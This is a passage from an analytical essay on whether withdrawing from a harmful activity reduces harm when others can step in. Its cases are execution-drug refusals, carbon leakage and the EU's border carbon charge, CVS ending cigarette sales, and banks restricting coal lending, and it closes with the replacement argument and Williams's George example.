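| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | 39 so far |

Executions more than halved between 1999 and 2010, from 98 to 46, before any manufacturer refused to supply drugs, and more than halved again by 2019. The first fall averaged 6.6% a year. If it had continued, there would have been about 300 executions from 2011 to 2019, compared with the actual 278. By this rough estimate, the refusals prevented about 20 executions in nine years, or 7%. The estimate is sensitive to the starting year, and the earlier trend might have slowed or sped up even without the refusals. The pandemic makes later years harder to interpret.

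Texas always found execution drugs, yet its executions fell 63%, from 24 in 2009 to 9 in 2019. In the rest of the country they fell 54%, from 28 to 13. If drug shortages had been the main cause of the national decline, executions should have fallen less in Texas than in the other states.

Sentencing and the courts probably explain more. Juries imposed 23 death sentences in 2025, down from a peak of 325 in 1986. Blick's *31 peines capitales exécutées aux USA jusqu'ici en 2026* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the death row population has fallen by 44% since 2000 and attributes the fall to better defence lawyers, fewer death sentences and the release of more than 200 people found innocent.

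The refusals mattered a lot in individual states, however. Ohio executed 56 people between 1999 and 2018 and has executed nobody since. Drug companies had threatened to stop selling to the state if it diverted their medicines to executions, which could have left state-run hospitals and clinics without those drugs. Governor Mike DeWine halted executions in 2020 because officials could not find drugs for them. Ohio could have adopted nitrogen or the firing squad, as other states did, so the pause has lasted partly because of political choices.

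A delay can also prevent some executions. South Carolina has executed seven people since 2024, but during its 13-year pause around 20 others left death row because they won appeals and received different sentences.

The recent rise in executions has more to do with Florida than with access to drugs. The national total went up by 22 in 2025, and Florida, where the governor decides when to sign death warrants, accounted for 18 of those, going from one execution to 19. South Carolina, Indiana and Louisiana, which had all struggled to get drugs, added five more between them, while the combined total for all other states fell by one. The Supreme Court refused every request to stop an execution that year.

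Florida has carried out 20 executions in 2026 and has scheduled two more for December. In August, *Florida's Outlier Status* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) described a decline everywhere else.

### Whether executions became more painful

Lethal injection often went wrong even when states could buy the drugs from manufacturers. Austin Sarat, a political scientist at Amherst College, counted botched executions from 1890 to 2010 and put the rate at about 7% for lethal injection, compared with 3% for all methods together. In 2022 the Death Penalty Information Center judged seven of 20 execution attempts to be "visibly problematic". The two counts use different definitions, so they can't be used to measure how much worse things became. Several of the problems in 2022 were failures to find a vein, which can happen with any drug.

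The move to pentobarbital alone may have helped in one respect, because it removed the paralytic that could hide a prisoner's pain. Witnesses often report that prisoners given pentobarbital go still in less than a minute, but it is less clear what they feel. NPR reviewed more than 200 lethal injections and found that 84% showed signs of fluid in the lungs, which can cause a sensation of drowning. A lawyer for South Carolina's prisons says prisoners lose consciousness too soon to feel it. If the fluid results from the size of the dose, buying the drug from a manufacturer would not prevent it.

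On 30 September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee and spent ten days in hospital. Of all the cases, hers most strongly suggests a defective drug. CBS News' *Christa Pike surviving her execution was "unparalleled"* quotes the Death Penalty Information Center's director, who knew of no other prisoner who had survived after receiving execution drugs.

Pike's lawyers believe that the pentobarbital had degraded. If so, manufacturers' refusals to supply the drug may have contributed, although the state has not revealed whether a manufacturer or a compounding pharmacy made it. But the execution team had also spent an hour trying to insert an IV line, and Pike said that her vein felt about to "bust". The drug may have leaked into her arm instead of reaching her brain, in which case even a perfect product might have failed. The state has not explained what happened.

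A 2022 investigation found that Tennessee's prison department routinely failed to test execution drugs for toxins and potency. WKMS's *Defense attorneys raise concerns about second Stanton investigation into Tennessee's lethal injection program* (2026) reports that Frank Strada, who took over the department in 2023, said under oath that he had considered only the recommendations on testing. The department then cut its protocol from more than 100 pages to 44 and dropped a requirement to practise inserting IV lines, according to CBS News' *Botched executions came after multiple changes to Tennessee's lethal injection protocol* (2026). The manufacturers' refusals did not force the state to make either change.

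Governor Bill Lee cancelled Tennessee's remaining execution of 2026 and ordered another investigation. In November a judge allowed death row prisoners to add the year's two failed executions to their lawsuit against the state's lethal injection protocol. The state had argued for more than a year that the prisoners' fears were speculative, according to WKNO's *Tennessee’s failed executions will now factor into lawsuit challenging lethal injection protocol* (2026).

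### What the companies achieved

Critics of the refusals argue that they made executions crueller without stopping them. Executions with midazolam and nitrogen are the best evidence for this view, since several were long and states adopted both methods partly because they couldn't get better drugs. The evidence on compounded pentobarbital is weaker because, although suppliers like Greenpark raised the risk of a bad dose, most of the recorded failures have involved problems with veins.

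Defenders can reply that the refusals stopped executions in Ohio and delayed them elsewhere long enough for some prisoners to win their appeals. They also argue that the refusals forced states to defend their methods in court. Events in Tennessee and Alabama give that argument some support, but *Glossip* and the secrecy laws made other challenges harder.

Whether the refusals did net harm depends on what counts as harm. If they prevented 7% of executions, then by the break-even condition they did net harm once the remaining executions became more than about 8% worse on average. That could easily have happened if only the prisoner's pain counts, but it is much less likely if the death itself is most of the harm. Supporters of the death penalty don't regard a prevented execution as a benefit.

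The companies' own reason for refusing does not depend on this calculation. They say they make medicines to treat patients, and that using them to kill a prisoner is misuse. A company can hold this view even if it expects a compounding pharmacy to supply the drugs instead, because it is refusing to take part itself.

A manufacturer can choose how to refuse to supply drugs for executions. Hospira stopped making thiopental, which also cut off hospitals, while Lundbeck restricted who could buy pentobarbital and kept supplying patients.

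## Production and emissions that move when one region prices carbon

A steelmaker in a region that prices carbon dioxide may lose business without choosing to, unlike the drug manufacturers that chose to stop supplying prisons. The law raises its costs, and its customers may switch to a mill abroad that pays no carbon price. The emissions can then reappear elsewhere, as they can after a voluntary exit. Economists have modelled and measured this form of leakage more than any other, so it offers the best chance to compare forecasts with actual outcomes.

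Much of the research concerns the EU Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005. The EU caps emissions from power stations and large industrial plants and issues a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide under the cap. A plant must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. Companies can trade permits, and the market price of a permit is the EU's carbon price.

### How a carbon price moves emissions

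Foreign producers can take market share. A mill that pays for its emissions has to raise its prices or accept a smaller profit, and if it makes less steel, unregulated mills can make more. Investment can move too. A company may keep its old mill running but build the next one in a country with no carbon price, so the leakage appears only years later.

Emissions can also move without any trade in steel. When one region burns less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, by Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford, reports that various modelling studies found this to be the main source of leakage. The size of the effect depends on how fuel producers react. If they keep producing nearly as much as before, the price falls a long way and other countries burn much of what the region saved. If OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries,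 cuts output to hold the price up, leakage through the oil market may shrink drastically or even become negative.

Applying the oil elasticities that Prest and colleagues averaged to a cut in demand instead of supply gives a rough estimate that others would burn about 44% of the oil a region stops using. Leakage for all fuels together can be much lower, because a carbon price usually affects coal most, and modellers generally assume that coal output responds more readily to price than oil output does.

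### An example with steel

As an illustration, suppose that mills in a region about to price carbon make 100 million tonnes of steel a year. They emit 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and mills abroad emit 2.5 tonnes. The break-even replacement rate is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Once the carbon price takes effect, home output falls by 5 million tonnes and foreign output rises by 4 million, a replacement rate of 80%. The table shows emissions in millions of tonnes, first if the home mills only reduce output, and then if they also cut their emissions to 1.3 tonnes per tonne of steel.

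| | Home mills only lose output | Home mills also become cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Home emissions before | 150 | 150 |
| Home emissions after | 142.5 | 123.5 |
| Fall at home | 7.5 | 26.5 |
| Rise abroad | 10 | 10 |
| Net change | +2.5 | −16.5 |
| Leakage rate | 133% | 38% |

In both columns, the lost output raises total emissions, but in the second, cleaner production reduces them by far more. A firm that leaves a business reduces harm only by giving up the activity, which leaves demand for competitors to meet. A carbon price also pushes firms to carry on the same activity with lower emissions, and this part of the reduction doesn't shift production to competitors.

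### What the models predicted

The forecasts come from models of the world economy in which regions and industries respond to prices. A computer finds the prices at which all markets balance, first without a new climate policy and then with one. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several such models for the Energy Modeling Forum, an international group of modelling experts. All the models used the same base data and had a coalition of developed countries act alone to cut global emissions by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%.

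Branger and Quirion's 2014 meta-analysis of 25 studies found that carbon leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%.

Forecasts from individual models have been much more extreme. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, cite leakage forecasts for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, that range from below zero to 100%. Much depends on how easily buyers will switch from domestic to foreign steel, because more production moves when switching is easier.

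### What researchers measured

If the EU's carbon price had driven production abroad, Europe should have imported more of the goods that the price made expensive to produce. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, measured trade both by value and by the carbon emitted in making the goods, and found no evidence of such leakage.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinational companies, which should find it easiest to move production because they already have plants in several regions. They used emissions that 1,122 companies had reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The EU scheme covered 261 of these companies. They tested whether the European share of a company's emissions fell faster at regulated companies than at unregulated ones. The difference was close to zero, including in industries that the European Commission considered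 most at risk. Regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9% on average in the full sample, but their emissions elsewhere didn't rise significantly.

A result of zero could mean that the data were too noisy to show an effect. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore calculated the largest leakage rate that their results could not exclude, which was about 14%. For companies that already had emissions in Europe when they first reported, it was about 6%. The higher figure is above the models' average forecast of 12%, so "no evidence of leakage" in Europe doesn't contradict the models.

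Unlike a comparison within companies, the models include sales lost to rival companies and the effect of cheaper fuel. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues caution that productivity may have changed differently in Europe than elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the carbon price, which could have hidden some leakage.

Other studies they review did find some movement. Borghesi, Franco and Marin found that the scheme slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries that Italian companies opened and had a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries, especially in heavily traded industries. Koch and Basse Mama found more foreign investment by German multinationals, concentrated among a few companies with relatively little fixed capital. Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with Kyoto targets imported 8% more embodied carbon from countries without them. But Colmer and colleagues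 found that French manufacturers cut their emissions by 8–12% without losing jobs or value added, which resembles the second column of the steel example.

The clearest evidence of substantial leakage comes from California, which introduced a cap on industrial emissions in 2013. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 American plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states, but raised emissions at their plants outside California by 29% relative to companies with no Californian plants. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%, which implies a leakage rate above 100%. Companies with easier access to money did not noticeably change their emissions in either place.

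Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to how companies ration money. A company with ample funds can keep every profitable plant running, but one short of funds has to choose between plants, and even a modest carbon cost can make a Californian plant the worse choice. Companies short of funds also tended to have more spare capacity, and they mostly shifted production to similar plants that could take it on without new construction.

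The rise in total emissions is harder to explain. Bartram and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in how much the plants produced, not how efficiently. Moving the same output between equally efficient plants would leave total emissions about the same, so an increase of up to 21% suggests another cause as well. For example, companies that were short of money might have been recovering from the recession in ways the comparison did not fully capture. The evidence that production moved is stronger than the evidence that the policy raised these companies' overall emissions.

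### Why leakage in Europe was small, and why it may grow

A company that moves production from California to Texas crosses no customs border and may already own a half-empty plant there. A European steelmaker's foreign competitors, by contrast, have to ship a heavy product a long way. If foreign steel costs the same to make but €40 a tonne to ship, the European mill keeps its customers as long as its permits cost less than €40 per tonne of steel. The mill in the example emits 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. Even if it had to buy all its permits, it would have paid €6 per tonne of steel at the 2013 carbon price of €4 and €36 at the 2008 price of €24. At €75, close to the price in the first half of 2026, it would pay about €113 and lose its customers.

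The EU also gave free permits to industries it considered at risk of leakage. A company with free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell the permits it doesn't need. But a plant that closes generally stops receiving them, so its owner has a reason to keep it open. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that free permits and low permit prices are the two most likely explanations for their result. They also found weak evidence that regulated companies' emissions outside Europe fell when permit prices were higher. This could happen if cleaner methods developed for a company's European plants spread to its other plants.

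Both protections have weakened since the data ended in 2014. Permits now cost several times as much as they did in 2013, and the EU plans to phase out the free ones. The European results are good evidence that a low carbon price with generous exemptions causes little leakage, but they are a poor guide to how much leakage a price of €75 would cause without those exemptions. That will depend heavily on whether other countries also adopt carbon prices.

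### The EU's charge on imported carbon

The EU has introduced a charge on imports, called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), to replace the free permits. It covers certain iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen products. Since October 2023, importers have had to report the emissions from making these goods, and goods imported since 1 January 2026 also incur the charge.

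The importer has to buy certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The number required is based on the emissions from making the goods, minus the amount that free permits would have covered for an EU producer and any emissions on which the producer has already paid a carbon price abroad (Mondaq, 2026). In 2026 the price of a certificate is the quarterly average at EU permit auctions, which was €75.36 in the first quarter and €75.28 in the second, according to Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026).

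Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel from the foreign mill in the example, which emits 2.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and free permits would have covered 1.3 of those tonnes. The importer needs 1,200 certificates, which cost about €90,000 at the first-quarter price, or €90 per tonne of steel. If the mill's own government had charged a third of the EU price on those emissions, the bill would fall to about €60,000. With no free permits in the EU and no carbon price abroad, it would rise to about €188,000.

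The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. S&P Global's *Inside CBAM's first year* (2026) describes the charge as accelerating carbon pricing from India to Brazil. Carbon pricing abroad may eventually reduce leakage more than the charge itself, because it narrows the gap in carbon prices that causes production to move.

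The first year has produced little evidence about emissions. Importers have not yet paid anything, because certificates for 2026 go on sale in February 2027, and their first declarations are due by 30 September that year. The evidence so far is mainly reports from companies and advisers. Silva (2026), in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, quotes an adviser at the consultancy EY who says the EU charge and a British one due in January 2027 are already changing the steel trade. In Down To Earth's *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, the director of an Indian stainless steel company says some of its smaller European customers have stopped ordering. Another Indian manufacturer says the charge has not yet significantly affected the industry.

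The Indian director adds that these customers are switching to finished steel goods, most of which the charge does not cover. If foreign factories make those goods from the same steel, the emissions still occur abroad and no importer pays for them. On 1 December 2026 the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension to 417 downstream products from 2028*, this would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

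Exporters can also lower the charge by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and the rest elsewhere, which is called resource shuffling. Suppose a foreign company has two steelworks, each making 5 million tonnes a year. One emits 0.5 tonnes per tonne of steel and the other 2.5. The company sells 5 million tonnes to Europe. At first, half comes from each works, and producing it emits 7.5 million tonnes. If the company then supplies Europe only from the cleaner works, that figure falls to 2.5 million. The company's total emissions stay at 15 million tonnes, because its other customers now get the dirtier steel.

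The December deal gives the European Commission more power to act against harmful resource shuffling, partly by making goods easier to trace. Tracing would expose false claims about where steel came from, but the company in the example has made none. The EU could instead charge all steel from a country based on that country's average emissions. This would remove the gain from shuffling, but also most of the reward for cutting emissions at an individual plant.

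Even a border charge that nobody could avoid would leave some leakage, because it can't stop people elsewhere from burning fuel that has become cheaper. In the Energy Modeling Forum comparison, border charges reduced average leakage only from 12% to 8%, although that version also refunded carbon costs on exports, which the EU's mechanism doesn't do. Border charges also shift costs to other countries, some of which are poor. The countries that cut emissions lost three times as much income as the rest of the world without border charges, and about the same amount with them.

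### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Whether a region burns less coal or mines less, the change in the world price leads other countries to undo part of the cut. In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad proposed that countries that want to protect the climate could avoid both effects by buying foreign deposits that are barely worth mining, leaving them unused, and then limiting extraction at home.

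Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne, and closing mines at home would raise the price to $70 if nobody else mined more. The rising price would make it profitable to open foreign deposits that cost between $60 and $70 a tonne to mine, and their coal would replace some of the lost output. If the climate coalition has already bought those deposits, nobody can open them. Foreign supply then doesn't increase as the price rises from $60 to $70, so the replacement rate is zero.

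These deposits should also be cheap. Coal that costs $65 a tonne to mine is worth nothing in the ground when the price is $60, and at most $5 a tonne when the price is $70, compared with $50 for coal that costs $20 to mine. The coalition can therefore leave the most profitable deposits to their owners and pay only for those that would otherwise undo its policy.

Because the coalition limits supply and doesn't separately restrict its own demand, coal becomes more expensive everywhere instead of cheaper for everyone else. Users in countries without a climate policy therefore also have a reason to burn less, and a steelmaker gains nothing by moving. In Harstad's model, the outcome is as efficient as a worldwide agreement. The proposal is the reverse of the German lignite sale because the party that wants less harm acquires the asset and closes it.

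The model assumes that buyers and sellers make every deal that would benefit both. In practice, the coalition would have to find out what each deposit costs to mine, and the owner would have an incentive to claim that mining was about to start. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2016) analyses a related problem. A buyer who only wants a resource left alone has no reason to pay while the owner is conserving it, but the owner may be conserving it only in the hope of being paid. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid half its estimated value. It withdrew the offer in 2013 after receiving a tiny fraction of the money.

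A sale also works only if later governments honor it. A later government could take the deposit back or license another company to mine it, and would be more tempted to do so as the policy raised the price of coal. The coalition could instead lease deposits and stop paying if mining began, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the coal was worth mining.

Which deposits are worth buying also changes with technology. New drilling methods made large amounts of American shale oil and gas profitable within a few years, and a coalition that had bought only the deposits that were marginal in 2000 would have missed them. Producers with large, cheap reserves can also pump faster from fields already open, so for oil, OPEC's response could matter as much as the purchases.

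Buying oil deposits could reduce leakage even if it only partly worked. If the coalition bought enough deposits to halve other producers' response to price, the replacement rate would fall from 56%, the figure implied by Prest and colleagues' averages, to 39%.

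## Cigarettes at CVS and bank loans for coal: exits that were only partly replaced

In Harstad's coal proposal, a coalition pays to stop other producers from replacing the lost supply. Nobody made such payments when the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, or when dozens of banks restricted their lending to coal companies. Researchers still report that competitors replaced only part of the lost business in both cases, though some of the published figures look too large.

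### What smokers did when CVS stopped selling cigarettes

CVS removed tobacco from its more than 7,800 stores on 3 September 2014 and ran a large campaign encouraging smokers to quit. Tobacco had brought in about $2 billion a year, according to Fortune (2015). A cigarette does the same damage wherever the smoker buys it, so the exit could backfire only if total sales rose. Its effect depended on how many customers would buy their cigarettes somewhere else.

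Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, used data from a market research firm's panel of households, which scan everything they buy. Of the 8,952 households that bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling them, 185 bought them only at CVS, 453 at CVS and elsewhere, and 8,314 only elsewhere. The researchers followed the households for a year and counted one as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months. Of the CVS-only households, 31% stopped, compared with 19% of those that bought only elsewhere. After adjusting for income, past purchases and other differences, CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop (95% confidence interval 6% to 81%).

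CVS-only households were light buyers, with a median of 4 packs in three months compared with 10 for households that shopped elsewhere, and light buyers may stop more easily anyway. Polinski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the previous year, when CVS still sold cigarettes. That year, 17% of CVS-only households stopped buying, compared with 27% after the change, while the share among all other buyers stayed at 12%. This suggests a real effect, but only 25 households make up the 27%.

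About three quarters of the packs CVS sold to the panel seem to have gone to households that also bought cigarettes elsewhere, based on the number of households and their average purchases at CVS. Those households were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than people who had never bought them at CVS. Households that bought cigarettes only at CVS accounted for the remaining quarter. If their rate of stopping was 10 to 20 percentage points higher, the extra stopping removed only about 3–5% of CVS's former cigarette sales from the market. Any larger reduction must have come from people who kept smoking but bought less.

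### The claim that total sales fell by 1%

Polinski and colleagues also looked at total cigarette sales by pharmacies, supermarkets, petrol stations and other shops. They compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail pharmacy market with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, which had no CVS stores. They report that smokers in the 13 states bought about 5.3 fewer packs each over the following eight months, or 95 million packs in total, equal to 1% of sales.

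Those figures are inconsistent. If 5.3 packs were 1% of purchases, the average smoker would have bought 530 packs in eight months, more than two a day. Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers*, found that daily smokers in American cities averaged 14 cigarettes a day, or about 170 packs in eight months, which would make 5.3 packs about 3%. But they also cite an estimate that all pharmacies sold only 4.5% of American cigarettes in 2009. Even though CVS was strong in the 13 states and the pharmacy share was growing, a 3% fall would probably require most or all of its cigarette sales to have disappeared.

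Part of the problem may come from how Polinski and colleagues added up the effect. They estimated an immediate change in September 2014 and a change in the trend afterwards. The change in trend lowered purchases by a further 0.14 packs per smoker each month. The immediate change was an increase of 0.52 packs a month, but they left it out of the total because it was not statistically significant. Including it would add back about 4 packs over eight months and leave a reduction of only about 1 pack per smoker, or around 0.7% of purchases, with a wide margin of error.

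The choice of comparison states is another weakness, because anything else that made smoking change differently in those three western states would look like an effect of CVS's decision. CVS also paid for the study and took part in designing it, analyzing the data and approving the article. All six researchers worked for CVS at the time, and several owned its stock.

### What independent researchers found

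Researchers without ties to CVS have found smaller effects. Phillips and colleagues used a government survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas, carried out once before CVS stopped selling tobacco and twice after. They found no significant difference in how much daily smokers smoked. In the areas where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, occasional smokers cut down by about 0.4 cigarettes on each day they smoked, from an average of around 4. There was no such pattern for Rite Aid, which kept selling tobacco, so a general trend in areas with many chain pharmacies is a less likely explanation. But with only one survey before the change, the researchers could not check whether smoking in these areas was already falling faster.

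A study from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that more smokers tried to quit after CVS stopped selling tobacco. An early version, *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption* (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2018), put the increase at 1.1 percentage points in the quarter of counties with the most CVS stores per person. The published version, *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), reports a 2.2% increase in counties with a high density of CVS stores and no significant effect in rural areas. Neither version found a change in how many smokers smoked every day, and many attempts to quit fail.

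There is also direct evidence that customers went elsewhere. In *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?*, Goli and Chintagunta (2021) studied a national pharmacy chain, evidently CVS, that stopped selling tobacco. According to the Foster School of Business's *Unhealthy Sales*, its stores lost up to 4% of their total sales because smokers began buying other goods, such as milk and batteries, where they now bought cigarettes. Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?* reports that the researchers found little evidence that smokers' overall behaviour changed.

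The exit therefore probably did some good, mainly among people who smoked little, but other shops seem to have taken over most of the sales.

### How researchers measured the banks' exit from coal

The evidence that replacement was incomplete is stronger for coal lending. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024), Green and Vallee identified 82 banks that announced restrictions on coal finance between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt.

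Banks' coal policies differ a great deal. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out loans for new coal power stations and for mines that remove mountaintops. The British bank Barclays also set a timetable for dropping companies that earn much of their revenue from coal. To compare such policies, Green and Vallee listed the kinds of deal a coal company might ask for and calculated the share each policy banned. At their strictest, MUFG's policy scores 0.14 and Barclays' 0.93.

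They then measured how exposed each coal company was to these policies:

Exposure(f,t) = Σ w(f,b) · Strength(b,t).

Here w(f,b) is the share of company f's financing that came from bank b between 2009 and 2013, and Strength(b,t) is the score of that bank's policy in year t. The sum runs over all the company's banks. A company that got 60% of its money from a bank with a score of 0.5, and the rest from banks with no policy, has an exposure of 0.3. Using the banks from 2009 to 2013 matters because a company that saw the policies coming might have changed lenders, and a measure based on its current banks would then understate how much the policies had affected it.

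Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20% less each year. Small companies and mining companies were affected most. The comparison is between companies of similar size in the same country, which helps rule out national climate policy as the explanation. Green and Vallee also found that banks with strict policies cut their lending to the same company in the same year more than other banks did. A fall in the company's own demand for loans would not produce that difference.

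They found no sign that exposed companies formed relationships with new banks or raised more money by selling shares. Some replacement may still have taken place, because a company's existing banks could have taken a larger part in its loans. The data on how much each bank contributed are too noisy to tell.

### Whether coal plants closed or changed hands

Green and Vallee also followed 4,100 generating units at 1,313 coal power stations. After 2015, a plant whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure was 41% more likely to retire in a given year than a plant whose owner had none. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015. Among plants with public emissions data, emissions fell at the exposed plants that kept running.

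These closures were real reductions at the plants concerned, not changes of ownership. However, the analysis does not track sales, because the database links each plant to its current owner. Suppose an exposed company owned ten plants, closed two and sold five to a company that does not depend on these banks. The data would show the seller with five plants, two of them closed, which is a closure rate of 40% instead of 20%. The five sold plants, still running, would count as evidence that unexposed owners keep their plants open. Such sales would make the policies look more effective than they were.

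How much this matters depends on how many plants were sold. Green and Vallee cite research by Andonov and Rauh, who found that private, institutional and foreign owners held only 11% of coal power capacity in the United States. This limits the problem there, but we can infer little from it about other countries.

Other producers may also have increased their output. If an exposed company shuts a plant and a less exposed rival generates more power at its own, the method treats the rival's extra output as part of the comparison, not as leakage. In 2024 Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had cut emissions from coal power by about 1 gigatonne since 2015. They called this an upper bound because it ignored emissions from whatever electricity replaced the coal, and suggested halving it. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2025) gives a reduction of 0.62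 gigatonnes in emissions from energy production, and its wording suggests that this figure accounts for replacement power.

### Where other lenders can fill the gap

Some earlier attempts to cut off borrowers had no visible effect. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied banks that promised to limit lending to mountaintop-removal mining companies and found no meaningful change. Green and Vallee interpret this as banks failing to follow their own policies. They also cite research by Sachdeva and colleagues on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressured banks to drop certain kinds of business. The affected companies replaced their loans completely, apparently because few banks were involved.

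Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other lenders outside banks, could also replace bank loans. Records of bank loans and bonds miss much of it, so Green and Vallee checked the companies' accounts, which should include debt from any lender. Long-term debt fell at exposed companies there too, which suggests that private lenders had not replaced everything the banks withdrew. In 2023 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

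The accounts end in 2020 and the lending data in 2021, so they can't show whether private lenders have since taken over more of the business. They also predate the banks' retreat from joint climate commitments. The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members set climate targets for their lending, around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. Leaving it did not in itself cancel a bank's coal policy, but a bank that drops its policy could return to coal quickly because it already knows its former borrowers.

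### What made replacement difficult

Inconvenience reduced cigarette sales because some people buy cigarettes only when they see them. In surveys cited by Phillips and colleagues, 11–30% of cigarette purchases were unplanned. A smoker who would have bought a pack along with toothpaste may not make a separate trip for it. In a Canadian study cited in *Policies regulating retail environment to reduce tobacco availability*, a third of smokers said they would smoke less if they had to travel further to buy cigarettes. Inconvenience does less to stop a determined buyer, such as a daily smoker or a prison department looking for execution drugs.

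For coal companies, the obstacle was the time it takes to build a relationship with a new bank. A lender that has worked with a mining company for years knows how reliable its managers and figures are. A new lender has to find this out and may suspect that the old one left for a good reason. But any investor can buy shares on the open market, which is one reason selling a company's shares usually puts less pressure on it than refusing it a loan.

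How much business the remaining firms have to absorb depends on how many firms leave and how large their market shares are. Suppose ten banks each lend a coal company $10 million, and each is willing to lend at most $2 million more. If one bank leaves, the other nine can replace its loan, but if two leave, the other eight can replace only $16 million of the $20 million withdrawn. The elasticity formula used for oil assumes a small withdrawal, so it does not cover cases where the remaining firms run out of spare capacity.

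| Banks that leave | Lending withdrawn ($ million) | Extra lending by the others ($ million) | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| 6 | 60 | 8 | 13% |

In the last row, the share of lenders leaving equals the share of coal debt that banks with exit policies had provided. The real policies were weaker than a complete exit and took effect over several years, so actual replacement was probably higher than 13%.

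A single small firm lacks market share, and it can't achieve the effect of a joint exit unless it persuades others to join it. It may still have the other two advantages. A village shop can inconvenience every smoker nearby if it is the only one that sells cigarettes, and a small bank may be the only lender that knows a local company well. But a small firm's customers can usually buy or borrow elsewhere. According to *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, most independent pharmacies in California had stopped selling tobacco years earlier, while most chain pharmacies continued to sell it.

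When the first bank in the example leaves, the other nine replace all of its lending, so the company's borrowing does not fall. This uses up more than half of the $18 million that the nine could have added, so total lending falls by $4 million when a second bank leaves.

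## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A manager at the first of those ten banks could say, correctly, that leaving alone would not reduce the coal company's borrowing by a dollar, so the bank might as well stay and earn the interest. Maersk argued in a similar way that most ships would end up on South Asian beaches whatever it did, and some AI developers defend their work on the same ground. The replacement excuse is the claim that one's own participation is blameless because someone else would otherwise do the same. In full, the argument runs:

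1. The activity will go on at the same scale without me.
2. My replacement will do no less harm than I would.
3. Only outcomes matter in judging what I do.
4. So I may take part.

A more ambitious version of the argument is that a careful person ought to take part if their replacement would do more harm. Replacement doesn't have to be complete for this version to work, only large enough to meet the break-even condition.

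The argument's premise is often false. When banks withdrew coal loans, for example, other lenders replaced only part of them, so the activity did not continue at the same scale. Philosophers have been more interested in whether the conclusion follows when the premise is true.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his wife and small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.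 The older chemist is alarmed by that zeal, which is partly why he wants George to take the job.

This is the ambitious version of the argument. Williams grants its facts but attacks the premise that only outcomes matter. Utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, implies that George should accept. Williams objects that this answer is obvious to a utilitarian, because utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

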